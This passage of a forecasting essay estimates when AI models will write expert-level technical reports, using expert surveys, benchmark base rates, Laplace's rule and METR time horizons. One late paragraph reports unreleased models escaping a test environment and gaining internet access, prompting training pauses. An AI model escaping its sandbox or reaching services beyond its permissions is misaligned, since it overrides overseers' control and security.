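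The surveyors sent 19,874 invitations and received answers to about 10% of them. After they removed people they had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained. They suspect that this sample underrepresents people at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts recruits.

### Skill or luck

Alexander was impressed by the 2016 forecasts until he compared them with those from 2022, which were far less accurate, although the survey asked the same questions and again drew its respondents from the two machine-learning conferences. By 2023, nine milestones had come earlier than the 2022 median forecast and none had come later. Experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so early. They also predicted the order of the milestones poorly, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected and actual order.

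Some respondents in 2022 expected a poker milestone to be reached in the future, with a median date of 2027, although a program had already beaten top players in 2019. Alexander suspects that many experts choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as six for a task that seems hard but possible, whatever year it is. If so, the 2016 group was lucky that six years was about right. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the median date for a milestone moved three years later, which is halfway between keeping the same date and keeping the same number of years away.

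The answers also depended heavily on wording. In 2016, researchers gave a median of 2061 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2138 for the automation of every occupation. In the 2024 survey, the two dates were still 56 years apart. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate survey from 2019, in which some of the 2016 respondents answered again. Their combined date for human-level machines moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was so small that chance could explain the change, but people with settled views would probably have stayed closer to their first answers.

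The case against the 2022 experts is weaker than it looks. The earliest median in their table was 2024, so by 2023 milestones could have come early but not late, however good the forecasts were. Three of the nine early milestones had already happened before the survey, and some respondents may have assumed that the questions meant something harder. Five of the others arrived together with ChatGPT, three months after the survey closed, so those five misses reflect a single serious error, the failure to foresee ChatGPT.

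The same problem limits what the 2016 survey can show about skill. When forecast errors are correlated, n questions give only as much information about a forecaster's average bias as this number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the errors. Nobody has measured it for these surveys, but the 32 milestones would give about as much information as three independent questions if ρ were 0.3, or eight if it were 0.1. Either number is too small to distinguish a skilled group from a lucky one.

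Levermore found that AI had advanced faster than the 2016 forecasts predicted in generating text and writing code, and more slowly in games and robotics. However, the same few language models reached most of the text milestones, so these too may count as only one forecasting error, about short texts. None of the milestones required anything as long or as carefully sourced as the PFAS review.

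## What base rate should a forecaster start from?

The base rate depends mostly on which past cases a forecaster counts. Hard benchmarks, on which even the best model did badly at launch, are the easiest to count because their dates and scores are public. They suggest a chance of about 60% that the best score will rise from under 15% to 80% within 20 months, but adding or dropping a single case can change that estimate to 50% or 75%. Tests that grade whole documents are more like the PFAS review, but only two are old enough to count.

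### Seven hard benchmarks

Forecasters should fix the inclusion rule before they look at the results, or they will be tempted to leave out awkward cases. A workable rule has four conditions:

- The benchmark appeared in November 2024 or later, after the first reasoning models.
- The best model scored under 15% at launch.
- Scores run from 0 to 100%, so 50% and 80% are meaningful marks.
- At least one frontier model from 2026 has a published score.

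At least seven benchmarks qualify. The table shows the number of calendar months from each benchmark's launch to the first published score at or above each mark, so models may have reached some marks earlier than the table shows.

| Benchmark | Launch | Best score at launch | Months to 50% | Months to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | November 2024 | under 2% | 16 | at most 19 (inferred) |
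| Humanity's Last Exam | early 2025 | 13.4% | at most 20 | not after 20 (61.4%) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | about 4% | at most 11 | at most 11 (84.6%) |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | July 2025 | about 5–6% | 8–11 | at most 11 |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | March 2026 | 0.5% | 6 | not after 6 (62.7%) |
| FrontierMath Erdős | autumn 2026 | 3% | running | running |
| GDPx | November 2026 | 12% | running | running |

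Humanity's Last Exam contains expert-written questions from many academic fields, and ARC-AGI-2 consists of visual puzzles. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) requires models to settle 68 mathematical problems that nobody had solved by August 2026. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), introduced on 2 November, covers 11 fields of professional work, from chip design to law.

The dates for FrontierMath are the least certain, because Epoch AI corrected the test in June 2026. The best score on Tier 4, the test's hardest set, was 6.25% at launch, according to Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*. That is three of the 48 private problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that in March 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on Tier 4, or 18 problems, and 50% on Tiers 1–3.

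Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the correction fixed 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, leaving 41 private ones. If all 18 of GPT-5.4 Pro's solutions still counted and it also got three of the corrected problems right, it would have 21 of 41, or 51%, without having improved. So models passed 50% between 8 and 11 months after launch.

By mid-June, Claude Fable 5 had scored about 88% on the corrected Tier 4, according to the consultancy Digital Applied (2026). Tiers 1–3 are easier, so the best model had very probably passed 80% on them by then, though this is an inference from the Tier 4 score.

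For ARC-AGI-3, the table uses the standard harness because rival developers can't use the one with OpenAI's features, as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* notes. With that harness, scores would have reached 80% in only six months.

### Cases still running

Four of the seven benchmarks have not reached 80%. Statisticians call such cases censored, because the observation ended before the event happened. If a forecaster counts them as failures, the success rate is three in seven, or 43%, but this treats GDPx as a failure only weeks after its launch. Leaving them out makes the rate 100%, because only the successes remain.

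The Kaplan–Meier method avoids both mistakes by counting each benchmark only for as long as it has scores. Four benchmarks have at least 11 months of scores, and two of them, ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath Tier 4, reached 80% at that point, leaving half below 80%. At 19 months, only FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 and Humanity's Last Exam remained in the calculation, and one of them reached 80%. This halves the estimated share still below 80% to 25%, so the estimated chance of reaching 80% within 19 months is 75%.

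Censoring can also make progress seem to accelerate when it hasn't. Progress may well have sped up, but the drop in time to 50%, from 16 months for the oldest benchmark to six for ARC-AGI-3, is poor evidence for it. A benchmark from March 2026 can't have taken 16 months yet, and any slow ones from 2026 are still blank in the table.

### Laplace's rule and small samples

A simpler method counts only benchmarks launched at least 20 months ago. This excludes FrontierMath Tier 4, even though it has already reached 80%, because a benchmark of the same age that was still below 80% couldn't yet count as a failure. Of the three remaining benchmarks, two reached 80% in time.

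With so few cases, the raw rate is too extreme. All three benchmarks reached 50% within 20 months, but nobody should conclude that the next one is certain to. Laplace's rule corrects for this by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After k successes in n cases, the estimated chance of another success is:

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule gives a probability of (3 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 80%, for reaching 50%, and (2 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 60%, for reaching 80%. It assumes that every success rate from 0 to 100% was equally plausible before the count. Under that assumption, after two successes in three, there is a 90% chance that the true rate is between 25% and 90%.

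The next table shows how the chance of reaching 80% within 20 months moves when the list changes.

| Change to the list | Successes | Laplace estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 3 | 60% |
| Drop Humanity's Last Exam | 2 of 2 | 75% |
| Drop ARC-AGI-2 | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| Add FrontierMath Tier 4 early | 3 of 4 | 67% |
| Add OSWorld | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Add three forgotten failures | 2 of 6 | 38% |

OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, is excluded from the reference class only because it launched too early, in April 2024. The best score at launch was about 12%. Epoch AI reports that it had reached 72.6% by the end of 2025, just short of the threshold after 20 months. A forecaster who moved the starting date back to include OSWorld would also have to add every other hard benchmark from that period.

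The cases are not independent either. One model, Claude Fable 5, may have pushed scores on both FrontierMath sets past 80% at about the same time, and both sets come from the same organisation, so counting them as two successes overstates the evidence.

### Benchmarks that leave no record

The "forgotten failures" in the table are hypothetical, but some almost certainly exist. Nobody keeps a full register of benchmark launches. When models make no progress on a test, developers have nothing to announce, and the test's makers may stop running new models on it. Requiring a score from a 2026 model excludes these cases.

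Larger samples have the same problem. The 60 benchmarks in the saturation study by Akhtar and colleagues came from the technical reports of major developers, who choose which results to publish. In an older interview published by Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, the team behind an annual report on AI said they had analysed some 50 benchmarks and included just over 20, leaving some out because scores had barely moved. At least some of those omitted had scores near the ceiling, so the lack of movement didn't mean the tests were too hard for the models, but a reader who counted only the published benchmarks would still have overestimated the pace of improvement.

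Launch scores can also be artificially low. Humanity's Last Exam kept only questions that leading models of the time had failed, so a new model with different weaknesses would score higher even if it was no better overall. Scores on the exam have still risen more slowly than on the other three benchmarks with a long record, even though this selection should have made them rise quickly.

Experts' rules of thumb probably come from the same famous cases. Epoch AI writes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. In Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed*, a speaker estimates months for most benchmarks and a year or two for very good ones. The two estimates imply quite different base rates, and neither comes with a list of cases to check.

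### Tests that grade whole documents

Scores on the main tests of whole documents all started at 15% or higher. Most of these tests give partial credit, and any competent report earns some. The best system on DeepResearch Bench started at about 50 under the current judge, the best model on GDPval started at 47.6%, and scores on WritingBench started above 8 out of 10.

A forecaster can still ask how many whole-document tests that started below 80% reached it within a year. Only two have a long enough record:

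- GDPval launched in September 2025, and GPT-5.4 scored 83.0% in March 2026.
- DeepResearch Bench launched in June 2025 and had reached only 56.0 by September 2026.

One success in two document cases gives a Laplace estimate of 50%, with a 90% range from 14% to 86%. Two of the four hard benchmarks reached 80% within a year, which also gives 50%, but the agreement means little. Both document cases are also questionable. The later GDPval scores may come from an automated grader, and many of the tasks require spreadsheets or slides. Without GDPval, the estimate falls to 33%. DeepResearch Bench's formula makes a score of 80 practically impossible, and without that case the estimate rises to 67%.

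Scores on some of these tests rose faster than on the hard benchmarks, and on others more slowly. GDPval scores rose about 35 points in six months, while DeepResearch Bench scores rose from 50.0 to 56.0 in fifteen months under the same judge. DeepResearch Bench II and DRACO appeared in 2026 and are too recent to count. ResearchRubrics stood at 79.8% in September 2026, just short of the threshold.

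Other writing tests don't help much. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gathers public scores from seven writing benchmarks, but at least three of them concern stories or poems. AA-Briefcase, a test of long knowledge work, reports Elo ratings, which have no 50% or 80% mark. GPT-6 Astra scored about 90 points higher on it than the previous model, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). On the usual Elo scale, a gain of that size means winning about 63% of comparisons between the two.

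Stricter tests of professional work may eventually provide better cases. Every model scored zero in law on GDPx, according to the Turkish technology site Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026). A legal document scores zero on Harvey LAB-AA's main measure if it contains a material factual error, such as an invented citation, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Scores on a test of PFAS reviews with that rule would probably start low, and progress on it would be more comparable with progress on the hard benchmarks.

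### From half the time to four times in five

A model that succeeds 80% of the time is much more useful than one that succeeds half the time. The lag between these two levels of reliability is a third quantity that forecasters can estimate from past cases. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about three hours on software tasks, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. METR's 80% horizon passed three hours in May 2026, about nine months later.

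The lag also follows from the gap between a model's two horizons:

lag = doubling time × log₂(50% horizon / 80% horizon)

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes on METR's older set of tasks. The 50% horizon is 5.5 times as long, a difference of about 2.5 doublings. The 80% horizon therefore lags the 50% horizon by 7 months if horizons double every 89 days, 10 months if they double every four months, and 17 months if they double every seven months.

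The formula assumes both horizons grow at the same rate. METR finds that their trends are very similar and expects this to hold at higher success rates. Over shorter periods, their growth rates can differ. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a gap of 3.4 doublings, or about 14 months at the four-month pace.

The lag also depends on the version of the test. The three-hour figure for GPT-5 comes from the revised tasks, which METR says raised its horizon by 55%. On the older set, no model's 50% horizon passed three hours until Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so combining that date with the May result would cut the lag to six months. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, which is 3.5 doublings. A lag of nine months is therefore a rough figure even for software.

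Other kinds of work give a wider range.

| Kind of work | Lag from about 50% to 80% | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (OTIS Mock AIME) | 4–7 months | Scores from September 2024 to April 2025 |
| Three-hour software tasks | 9 months | METR's two horizons |
| Everyday tasks (LifeVal) | 9 months | Scores of two OpenAI models |
| OpenAI's research tasks | 8–9 months | Projection from March–October 2026 |
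| Short written answers (MIT survey) | 3.4 years | Projection from yearly growth in the odds |

LifeVal is OpenAI's test of tasks such as shopping and meal planning, with rubrics written by users. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored 49.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 80%, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*. This suggests a short lag is possible outside software, but OpenAI designed the test and built both models.

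The figure for research tasks comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Between March and October, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If the log-odds keep rising at those rates, going from 50% to 80% will take nine months for the shorter tasks and eight months for the longer ones. Success varied widely by type of task, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved code for running and serving models.

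Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives a reason to expect a longer lag. He calculates that the 80% horizon for real work inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. He attributes the difference to the tidiness of benchmark tasks.

### Why the lag may be longer for writing

The MIT survey is the only entry in the table based on written answers judged by people in the field. Its lag of 3.4 years is more than four times as long as the lag on METR's software tasks. The answers were short, so the figure may not apply to long reports, but it is a strong reason not to assume a lag of nine months.

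One likely cause is that software can't easily check for the failures that remain in writing. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes new tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing the five studies on which to base a PFAS purchase is probably more like these tasks than like fixing a bug.

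The meaning of "80%" also changes. On a test with rubrics, it usually means that the average report meets 80% of the criteria. An engineer cares more about whether 80% of reviews are good enough to use. If a review has ten essential parts and a model gets each right 80% of the time, independently, only 11% of its reviews would have all ten right. For 80% of reviews to have all ten right, the model would have to get each part right 97.8% of the time.

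Raising the success rate on each part from 80% to 97.8% requires a further gain of 2.4 in log-odds. That would take about 16 months at the pace implied by METR's nine-month lag, or six years at the survey's pace. Clustered errors would shorten both periods, but a forecaster who mistakes 80% on each part for 80% on the whole document could still predict success years too early.

Even when questions are easy, models find it harder to get several right than to get one right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on simple questions in families of four related prompts. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when every answer in a family had to be right. Most of the wrong answers concerned images, so the numbers themselves don't transfer to technical reports.

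Occasional success can be an early sign of reliable success. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 solved about 27% of FrontierMath problems in a single run and 46% at least once in 32 runs. Seven months after GPT-5's release, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1–3. For long reports, forecasters could have a model write the same review many times and count how often experts accept it. If they accept one in ten, the model can already do the work sometimes.

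### Choosing and widening a class

The best reference class is one where the same factors control the speed of progress as in the forecast event. For long technical writing, those factors are probably who grades the work, whether partial credit counts, and how close the first scores are to the threshold. The subject matters less, so a strict legal test is a better guide to PFAS reviews than a multiple-choice chemistry exam.

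If the closest reference class is too small, forecasters can relax one condition at a time and add every case that then qualifies. If the base rate barely changes, it is fairly safe to use. A large change means the condition matters, and the forecaster has to decide which class is more relevant instead of averaging the two without saying so.

A forecaster can also use the wide class as a starting point and let the narrow one adjust it. If the wide class has a success rate r and is worth m cases of the narrow kind, the combined estimate is:

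(k + m × r) / (n + m)

Laplace's rule is the special case where r is 50% and m is 2. Suppose one of five expert-graded tests of long reports had reached its threshold in time. If r is 60%, the rate from the hard benchmarks, and m is 2, the estimate is (1 + 2 × 0.6) / (5 + 2), or 31%. Choosing m means judging how similar the classes are, so forecasters should show the estimate for several values of m.

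Base rates are most open to criticism when the pace of progress changes. Cotra's forecast relied mainly on six years of slower growth and looked too low within two months (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Older benchmark records have the same weakness. Contextual AI found that the time it takes to solve a benchmark after its launch has changed significantly between periods. A reference class drawn mostly from earlier benchmarks would now make forecasts too slow.

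Restricting the class to recent cases fixes this, but it leaves very few cases and assumes that the recent pace will last. *METR Time Horizons* argues that it probably won't. It argues that time horizons have grown about tenfold a year because developers rapidly increased the computing they use for reinforcement learning, and that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of total computing. If this is right, the hard benchmarks of 2024–2026 come from an unusually fast period.

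A forecaster can allow for a changing pace by measuring the interval in capability instead of months. At 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, 20 months is about 23 points. The 60% estimate then becomes a 60% chance of reaching 80% by the time the best models have gained 23 points, which would take 40 months at half the pace or ten at double. For long documents, the conversion also works only if writing ability keeps up with the index, and GPT-5.2's apparently didn't.

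## How likely is a given level of writing by a given year?

There is roughly a 70% chance that, by the end of 2028, a publicly available model will write 5,000-word technical reports well enough that professionals accept half of them without edits. The chance that one will match an average specialist on a 10,000-word review by then is about 65%, and the chance that one will clearly beat a leading specialist is about 20%. Many of the inputs behind these estimates are illustrative judgments, and readers who disagree with one can change it and recalculate.

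### Three thresholds

| | Usable report | Average specialist | Leading specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | 5,000-word technical report | 10,000-word review | 10,000-word review |
| Pass mark | Accepted without edits in 50 of 100 cases | Preferred or tied in 25 of 50 blind pairs | Preferred in 40 of 50 blind pairs, with no material error |
| Judges | Three professionals who use such reports | Three specialists in the field | Three specialists, plus two people who check every source |
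| Rival text | None | By a specialist of ordinary standing | By someone whom peers rank among the field's best |
| Approximate cost | $90,000 | $820,000 | $2.3 million |

Some rules apply to every test. The model must be available to paying customers by 31 December 2028. It may search the web, run code and use up to $500 of computing per document, but nobody may help it after sending the request. It writes one document per topic, so its developer can't choose the best of several. The judges decide by majority.

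A material error is one that would change the reader's decision, or a false source for a claim the recommendation depends on. A review with such an error counts as a loss against the leading specialist, even if the judges preferred it.

The ban on human help matters because people already publish documents that models mostly drafted. Three language models did most of the drafting for *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND. The researchers directed the work, checked the facts and revised the text, so the report's publication doesn't show how good the drafts were.

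The number of attempts allowed matters just as much. *By the end of 2028 will AI be able to write* is a question on the prediction site Manifold about whether a model can get an original philosophy article into one of 26 well-regarded journals. The rules forbid human help with the topic, research or prose, and the reviewers must not know that a model wrote the article. But attempts are unlimited, so a model could pass even if journals accepted only one in a hundred of its articles. In April 2025 traders gave this a 49% chance.

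The organisers would also have to make sure that people wrote the rival reviews. If a specialist drafted with a model, the comparison would be between two models, one of them with an expert editor. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, ran a detector on 969 position papers submitted in 2026 and found signs of AI text throughout 28.2% of them.

Even with 100 reports, a model can pass by luck. A model whose true acceptance rate is 45% has about an 18% chance of reaching 50 out of 100. If five such models took the test independently, the chance that at least one would pass is 63%. A model that passes should therefore do a second round on new topics and have an acceptance rate of at least 50% over both rounds, which cuts the 45% model's chance of passing to under 10%.

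Nearly all of the cost is paying people for their time. The estimates in the table assume $100 an hour for most people and $250 for leading specialists, who would need about 140 hours per review. Running the model costs very little by comparison. According to Scientific American, one of the researchers behind the AI Scientist system estimated that it produced a passable machine-learning paper in 15 hours for about $140. The paper's faults included invented references and duplicated figures, which is why the strictest test includes paying people to open the sources.

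### What the trends imply

The MIT survey of short work answers provides the closest trend for the usable report. For 90-minute tasks, the log-odds that an answer needed no edits were 0.85 in summer 2025 and rising by about 0.35 a year. At that rate, they would rise by another 1.19 by the end of 2028.

A 5,000-word report might take a professional 40 hours, or 27 times as long as the survey tasks. The survey and METR's software tasks disagree about how quickly success falls with length, so it makes sense to try both slopes:

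- With the survey's slope, 0.85 − 0.39 + 1.19 = 1.65, an acceptance rate of 84%.
- With the software slope, 0.85 − 1.54 + 1.19 = 0.50, an acceptance rate of 62%.

Both projections are above 50%, but neither slope comes from long reports, so either could be badly wrong. One way to allow for this is to take the midpoint in log-odds, 1.08, and assume a bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of 1.6. The true acceptance rate then has about a two-in-three chance of being between 37% and 94%, and a 75% chance of being above 50%.

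The same calculation gives an acceptance rate of about 58% for December 2026, so today's models may already meet this threshold without anyone having checked. Most of the uncertainty is about whether results for short answers carry over to long reports. A trial with current models would probably reduce that uncertainty more than two more years of scores on short tasks would.

For writing at the level of the average specialist, the best starting point is GDPval, where GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of comparisons with professionals in April 2026. Those tasks took people about seven hours, and the review would take about 20 times as long. Adjusting for that difference with the software slope lowers the log-odds of a win or tie from 1.73 to 0.32, or about 58%. If progress continues at the survey's pace, the log-odds rise to 1.27, or about 78%, by the end of 2028.

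Halving the odds to allow for GDPval's tidy requests and possibly automated grading lowers the predicted share of wins and ties to 0.58. With the same margin of error, the model has about a 65% chance of winning or tying at least half of the comparisons.

Comparing the model with a leading specialist requires another assumption, here that the specialist's review beats an average review 75% of the time. If preferences work like chess ratings, this lowers the model's log-odds of winning by 1.10, so it would win about 37% of comparisons against the leading specialist. It needs to win 80% to pass, and there is about a 12% chance that the projection is too low by that much. Some models that judges prefer would still make too many material errors, so a reasonable estimate of the chance of meeting both conditions is 8%.

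### What past cases imply

In tests of whole documents, one of two cases succeeded, which gives a base rate of 50% for the usable report after Laplace's correction. The successful case was GDPval, which the trend estimate for the average specialist already relies on, so including it in the base rate for that level too would count the same scores twice.

Without GDPval, the only case left is DeepResearch Bench, which counts as a failure. One case is too few, so a forecaster can include the 60% success rate of the hard benchmarks, weighted as two cases. The estimate is then (0 + 2 × 0.6) / (1 + 2), or 40%.

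No past case resembles the leading-specialist test, so this estimate starts from the 40% chance that a model matches an average specialist by the deadline. If one in four such models also got far enough ahead of a leading specialist by then, which is a guess, the chance of passing would be roughly 10%.

Language models may be a poor source for these inputs. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on scientific advances announced after the models' training data ended. The models correctly predicted whether an advance would happen between 43% and 53% of the time, while answering "no" every time would have scored 57%. GPT-5.4 also predicted dates that were an average of 9.5 months too late.

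The delay comes partly from the test. The questions about dates cover only advances that had happened by March 2026, so any forecaster who allowed for later dates would look slow. The yes-or-no results don't have this problem, and they are a good reason not to let a model choose the base rate.

### Combining the estimates in log-odds

The formula for combining the two estimates is:

p = sigmoid(w × logit(p_trend) + (1 − w) × logit(p_base))

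Logit turns a probability into log-odds, sigmoid does the reverse, and w is the weight on the trend, between 0 and 1. For the usable report, the trend gives 75% and past cases give 50%, which are log-odds of 1.10 and 0. With w at 0.6, the combined log-odds are 0.6 × 1.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.66, a probability of 66%.

A plain weighted average would give 65%, so the choice of method hardly matters for middling probabilities, but it matters a lot near 0% or 100%. If the trend gave 99% instead of 75%, the formula would give 94% and the plain average 79%. Combining in log-odds treats 99% as a much stronger claim than 90%, so forecasters should use it only if they trust their extreme estimates that much. An input of exactly 0% or 100% would override the other estimate.

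Setting w to 0.6 gives the trend slightly more weight because forecasters who relied on their sense of what was plausible have often underestimated the pace of progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds the same error over the last 18 months. But the trend here comes from short documents, so a much higher weight would be hard to defend. Changing w to 0.4 or 0.8 changes the 66% to 61% or 71%.

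| Illustrative judgments | Usable report | Average specialist | Leading specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the trend | 75% | 65% | 8% |
| From past cases | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Combined, w = 0.6 | 66% | 55% | 9% |
| Chance of a published test | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| Shown in public by the end of 2028 | 46% | 28% | 3% |

The formula can't account for evidence that the two estimates share. If both rest on the same benchmark, a single observation looks like agreement between independent methods. Removing GDPval from the base rate for the average specialist dealt with the most obvious case. A weaker overlap remains because nearly all the scores behind both estimates come from the same few frontier models.

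### Whether anyone runs the test

The last row of the table is the chance that a model has the capability, multiplied by the chance that, if one does, someone runs a qualifying test and publishes the result. For the usable report, this is 66% × 0.7 = 46%. Using the overall chance of a published test would give too low a figure, because developers are more eager to publish successes than failures.

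The factors fall from 70% to 30% mainly because of cost. Any large developer could spend $90,000 to show that professionals accept its model's reports. Paying $2.3 million to compare a model with the best specialists in one field is a harder decision, especially if cheaper evidence already persuades customers. Rules about exactly which test counts lower the chance further, since a developer would probably run a slightly different one.

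A bet that resolves on published results should therefore use 46%, while a water company deciding whether to train its own report writers should use 66%. The difference between these probabilities is not due to how well models write.

### Why the pace may change

The projections assume that writing keeps improving at the survey's pace. The strongest evidence of faster progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is based on eleven weeks of work inside the company. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

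The estimate comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which its models' scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis. The ratio drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. For a forecast about the best model from any company, 1.4 is probably the better figure.

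METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. This matters for forecasts of 2028 because better models could then speed up work on their successors. But outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

The evidence for acceleration also depends on models that the public can't use. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could still argue for a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. The internal models released or trained since then make that argument hard to sustain.

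The speed-up may not extend to writing, since the measured gains are on well-specified tasks. Opinions of the newest models are mixed. In *AI #196*, from late November 2026, Zvi wrote that models are still remarkably bad at writing, but he also quoted people who praise the prose of Google's Gemini Neon. One of them, the journalist Kelsey Piper, finds it very hard to get good prose from any model but says that Gemini picks out the valuable parts of an experiment's results. Selection is the greatest weakness of current reports, so her remark is more encouraging for the PFAS review than praise for Gemini's style would be. These are informal impressions, and Piper tested the models' prose on detective fiction.

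If progress from now on is 1.4 times as fast as the survey's pace, the estimate for the usable report rises from 66% to 70%. At twice the survey's pace it rises to 76%, and at half the pace it falls to 61%. The changes are small because only two years remain and the base rate stays at 50% in each case.

Shortages of chips or electricity could produce the slower case. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* quotes METR as saying it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and that it has seen no evidence of significant bottlenecks. However, models doing research still need compute to run experiments, so a shortage could limit them even if they produced plenty of ideas. According to Zvi, Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

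Pauses have so far been too short to change the forecast much. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI paused again in September after another model gained limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Losing a month of progress lowers the 66% by less than one percentage point. An industry-wide pause of a full year would lower it to about 61%.

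### Models that exist but stay private

A laboratory can have a capability for months before customers do. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal safety tests. Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, was out by late November. Between July and October, Anthropic finished training three models that it had not released when METR published its report.

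The trends above come from released models, so the 66% already includes the usual delay between training and release. The chance that some laboratory has such a model in-house by the end of 2028 is slightly higher, at 68% if that delay is six months. A withheld model should lower the forecast only if it is a sign that delays are getting longer. Another six months of delay would lower the forecast from 66% to 63%.

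The delay could grow for more capable models, because a model that can do excellent research may also be dangerous in other ways. This affects the leading-specialist threshold most. A developer could also release such a model with restrictions unrelated to water treatment, and it would still count.

### What other forecasters expect by 2030

Most prominent forecasts are about AI in general, with definitions far broader than one kind of document.

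Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give the fastest of these forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published by the AI Futures Project on 10 November. They expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

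In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change and slightly more confidence. Even under the fastest of the group's models then, the acceleration the group now infers from METR's report had less than a 4% chance of happening. The forecast deserves attention, but it needs a wide margin of error because it can move so far in three months.

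Others read the same evidence more cautiously. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows that compounding acceleration would lead to superintelligence within a year, but calls this a naive extrapolation. Naam thinks benchmark trends overstate what models can do, and cites internal data from Google and OpenAI.

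| Forecast | Made in | Milestone | Date or chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus and Manifold, collected by AI Digest | June 2026 | AGI, with varying definitions | 27% before 2028, 49% before 2030 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | Median August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system, including robotics | Median October 2032 |
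| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | Better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it happens by 2100 |

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, which explains part of this spread. Sarma and colleagues find that people, including colleagues in one organisation, still disagree substantially when they have the same definition and information.

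The chance of reaching a broad milestone by a given year sets a minimum for the chance of reaching a narrower one it includes. If AI is better than top experts at virtually everything, it can almost certainly write the review, but it could write the review without being able to do every office job. The experts' median of 2050 is therefore compatible with a 66% chance of usable reports by 2028. The AI Futures forecast is not compatible with a 9% chance of beating a leading specialist, because it implies a minimum chance several times higher.

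### Open questions about AI-written work

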